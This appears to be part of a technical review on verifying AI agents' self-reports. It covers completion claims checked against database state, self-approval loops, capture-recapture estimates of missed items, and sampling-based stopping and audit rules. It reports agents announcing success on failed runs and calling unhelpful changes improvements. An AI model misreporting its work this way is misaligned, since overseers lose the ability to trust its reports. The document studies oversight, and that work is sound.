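A supervisor who can examine the task itself may not need the agent's report. Researchers differ on how far to trust the report. Wang and colleagues conclude that software controlling a task shouldn't rely on the model's reports alone, and should check them against the task's actual state wherever it can read that state independently. SeekerGym supports calibrated reports on the grounds that nothing else measures progress in an open-ended search. Yang and colleagues add that agents' stated confidence partly separates right judgements from wrong ones, so people can use it to decide what to verify.

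Much of this disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. If an agent says it updated a customer's record, a program can look up the record, so the agent's opinion adds little. But nobody can look up the studies an agent missed to check its claim that it found 80% of the relevant ones.

| Task | Outside evidence | What the report is still good for |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a customer's record | The database, at once | Deciding when to run the check |
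| Raising a website's sign-ups | Visitor figures, late and noisy | A provisional guess |
| Screening a fixed collection | A random sample of the unread documents | Deciding when to start sampling |
| Searching the open literature | The overlap between separate searches | A second estimate, with a calibrated interval |

Calibration also needs past runs with measured progress, so a team that uses calibrated reports already depends on outside evidence from those runs.

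The dispute is over tasks whose state can be read, but only with considerable effort, because someone has to write a check for each kind of task. Wang and colleagues compared two ways to end a run that take less work: when the agent gave a completion tag, or when it stopped calling tools. The version with tags completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks. Only 1.6% of its runs ended on a premature claim of completion, while 22.7% ended because a tag was missing. This suggests that missing reports can cause more trouble than false ones, but it doesn't show what reading the state would have achieved, since both versions relied on the agent's behaviour and only one prompt contained reporting instructions.

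### Agents that approve their own work

Some agents work in a loop, making a change, judging whether it helped and moving on to the next. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested such a loop on a task whose success the agent couldn't see. The agent edited a website's sign-up pages over six cycles. A simulator that the agent couldn't access then calculated the number of sign-ups from four properties of the pages: whether they had a clear sign-up button, their size, the number of steps and the length of the text.

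Park and Choi varied what decided whether a change went live. In one version, the agent's own claim of improvement was enough. In another, a stronger model with instructions to reject any change without good evidence read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. In the third, software approved a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. Each version ran three times, for 54 cycles in all.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of its changes failed to raise sign-ups. The table shows averages over the three runs, each of which started from about 33 sign-ups.

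| Who approved changes | Approved changes that didn't help | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Software that read the sign-ups | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

In one run where the agent approved its own changes, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer endorsements and an extra email field, which it also described as improvements, but sign-ups fell to 91.

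The stronger model also rejected 38% of the changes that would have helped. Success on a second task meant meeting five listed requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as a form with an email field and between 40 and 80 words of text. The same model approved no useless changes on that task, so its errors on the first task probably came from missing information. The agent that approved its own work still accepted every change on the second task, and half of them achieved nothing.

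This was a small pilot with one agent model and one open-ended task. The 0% in the last row is guaranteed, because the software approved only changes that raised sign-ups. Park and Choi had originally planned to count only changes with exactly zero effect, and by that definition all three versions would score 0%. They disclose the revised definition, and counting harmful changes makes sense, but the 56% also depends on how they weighted the four page properties. The stronger model's figures correspond to approving about four of ten unhelpful changes and five of eight helpful ones, a result that random approval could easily match.

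A claim that an agent makes every time can't be used to distinguish good changes from bad ones, regardless of sample size or calibration. How much harm this does will vary by task.

The outside measure had its own flaw. When the agent removed the email verification step, the simulator counted the extra sign-ups as a gain, although some might have been fake accounts. Real visitor figures are also delayed and noisy, so software that requires an immediate rise would reject some good changes.

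### Completion claims and the actual state

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages with the final database in 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families. Of these runs, 1,730 failed. The agent still announced success in 45% to 48% of the failed airline and retail runs, and in 3% of the failed telecom runs.

A supervisor who receives a claim of success needs to know what share of such claims are false. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 12% of the claims on airline and retail tasks were false, compared with 0.4% on telecom tasks. Telecom customers can check their own phones, which may make the agent less likely to claim success falsely, but the telecom tasks produced only 15 false claims and differ from the others in other ways.

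Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps. Two of the agent designs sometimes reported failure in a status field, but 75.8% of their statuses on failed tasks were still "success". The other two designs wrote "success" whenever they finished, so their status carried no information.

Asking another language model to read the run helped little. None of Advani's five judges reached an AUROC above 0.65 on customer service, even with the full task specification in the prompt, because confident wording misled them. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on unfamiliar tasks. Inspecting the 10% of runs that this model rated most suspicious would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the inspected runs would be fine. The word model did much worse when Advani trained it on airline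 tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, so it is useful for choosing which runs to inspect but not for deciding which ones succeeded.

Chen and colleagues found larger errors among agents that saw only images of simulated homes. In the ten models they examined closely, 65% to 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress, meaning it had neither moved closer to its target nor changed any relevant object. The agent may have misread the scene or reported success to end the run, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

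Conformal intervals are little help when an agent reports that a task is complete (1) but has made no progress (0). This is the largest possible error, and if more than a tenth of an agent's reports were like this, a 90% interval would need a half-width of 1, which covers every possible value. A program that only checked whether anything relevant had changed would catch most of these reports.

Checking only when the agent claims success would miss cases where it succeeds but doesn't report it. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 of 1,000 episodes, but in 201 of those it ran out of steps without reporting success. The software should therefore also check at regular intervals.

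Giving the agent better feedback doesn't replace the check either. Chen and colleagues told agents when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. The share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed and correctly reported rose by 13.0 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4, that share rose by only 0.9 points, partly because it ran out of steps more often, although the share of episodes with false reports fell by 23 points. GPT-5.4 made barely fewer false reports, and more than half of its episodes still ended with one.

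### Estimating what a search has missed

In an open-ended search, a team can run two separate searches and compare the results to estimate the total without asking the agent. Ecologists call this capture–recapture because they use it to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second sample.

Suppose one search finds 40 items and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first search found 20 of the second search's 30 items, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of everything, the total is 40 / (2/3) = 60. In general, the estimate is

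N = n₁n₂ / m,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by the two searches and m is the number they share. Together, the searches found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different items, so the combined collection is about 83% complete.

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. Chapman's version for small counts, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, gives 59.5 with a standard error of about 5, so the total is likely between 50 and 70, and the collection between 72% and 100% complete. If the method's main assumption holds, this is much more precise than the intervals in SeekerGym.

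The estimate assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that an item found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Suppose 40 more items are in a database that neither search can open. The true total is then 100 and the collection is only 50% complete, but the searches still find 40 and 30 items, with 20 in common. The estimate is therefore still 60, and the error can't be detected from the results. Items that are easy for both searches to find also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap. Telling the second search to avoid what the first one found would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high.

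In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) used the method to estimate how many actions were missing from every log of an agent's run. Comparing activity logs with a separate record of the final state gave 95% intervals that contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 excluded runs count as misses. Intervals based on two activity logs alone, which tended to lose records at the same moments, contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. In a simulation where the logs lost records 1.2 times as often for actions that left no trace in the final state, only 19% of the intervals contained the true count, although they were hardly any wider than before.

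Two searches by the same model probably resemble those two activity logs, because the model may miss the same subjects each time. A different search engine, a model from another company or a human librarian would be a better choice for the second search. Even then, it is safer to treat the estimated total as a minimum.

Irrelevant results, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If the first search had found all 40 relevant items, and 10 of the second search's 30 were irrelevant, the true total would be 40, but the estimate would still be 60. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives the general rule that, when one list is complete, the estimate equals the true total divided by the share of correct entries in the other list. Listing the same article under two titles also inflates the estimate, because the software fails to match the two entries.

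Ordinary software should do the calculation. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions called for capture–recapture. The agent named the method in its work but instead scaled up from a small sample. Its totals were far from the truth, and a corrected run came much closer.

### Stopping rules from document review

Lawyers and medical researchers who review a fixed collection of documents have an advantage over someone searching the open web because they can randomly sample the unread ones.

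*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that, without further assumptions, you can't tell how many relevant documents were missed unless you sample the unselected ones. Labels on the selected documents would be the same whether all the others were relevant or none were. Checking an agent's findings more carefully therefore can't establish how much it missed.

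Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, turn such a sample into a stopping rule. Suppose a search has found r relevant documents, N remain unread, and the user wants a share τ of all the relevant ones. The reviewer reads n of the unread documents at random and finds k more that are relevant. The target is still unmet only if the unread documents originally included at least

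K = ⌊(r + k)/τ − r + 1⌋

relevant ones, where the brackets mean rounding down. The reviewer then calculates the probability of finding k or fewer in a sample of n if exactly K of the N were relevant. If it is below 5%, the review can stop.

For example, suppose a search has found 95 relevant documents and left 1,000 unread. For a target of 95%, K is 6, and the reviewer has to read 393 random documents without finding a relevant one. For a target of 80%, K is 24 and about 116 documents are enough.

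On 21 collections from past reviews, with a target of 95%, this rule stopped too early in 3.3% of trials and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row, a common rule of thumb, saved 41% of the reading but missed the target in 39% of trials. The formal rule still works when the search is poor, but it saves less reading. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen don't formally correct for repeating the test as the sample grows, though their error rate stayed below 5%.

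The rule takes a lot of work to apply when relevant documents are rare. In one collection, the search had found 45 of the 47 relevant documents, but the reviewer still had to rule out that three or more remained among the 5,029 unread ones.

An agent's supervisor could use the same rule for a company's files or any other collection that software can sample. Some users don't need to find nearly everything, though. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) proposes stopping when the review has met the user's information need. This produced results comparable to rules with a target share, and reviewers had to examine substantially fewer documents.

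### Choosing which runs to inspect

A team that can't inspect every run can use the reports to decide where to look. It might choose runs where the agent claims completion but changed nothing, states low confidence, or disagrees with an outside estimate. This finds more errors per hour than inspecting runs at random, but the team still needs a random sample.

The first reason is that checking only the flagged runs can't show how many errors the selection rule misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's argument about selected documents also applies to flagged runs. Advani's word model would fail to flag 28% of false successes. If a team inspects 100 random unflagged runs and finds no false success, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the unflagged runs are false successes.

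Second, runs flagged as suspicious make a biased calibration set. In Advani's test, about 7% of all runs were false successes, compared with half of the flagged runs. If false successes were off by 0.50 and all other reports by at most 0.10, calibrating on flagged runs would give a half-width of 0.50, while calibrating on a large random sample would give at most 0.10.

The bias can also make intervals too narrow. Suppose an agent expresses doubt in 40 of 200 runs, and its errors in those runs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.10. Of the 160 confident runs, 120 have errors spread over the same range, but 40 are off by 0.40. A team that inspects only the doubtful runs will choose a half-width of about 0.09. That covers 90% of the 160 runs with small errors and none of the other 40, so coverage over all 200 runs is 72%.

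A team with 200 runs a week and time to inspect 30 could draw 15 at random from all 200, then pick the 15 most suspicious of the rest. Picking the suspicious runs first would leave the random sample with too few large errors. Two weeks would give 30 random cases for recalibration, as long as the agent and the mix of tasks stayed the same. The random cases could also serve as the audits for prediction-powered inference.

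The suspicious runs are the better source of ideas for improving the prompt or selection rule because they contain more errors. A new prompt still needs new calibration cases.

The team can add suspicious runs to the calibration set if it chose them by a rule that gave each run a known chance of inspection. If it inspects every flagged run and a random tenth of the others, each inspected unflagged run should count ten times as much as a flagged one. The weighted conformal method for a changed mix of tasks can use these weights. The method doesn't work if someone picks runs by instinct, because each run's chance of inspection is then unknown.
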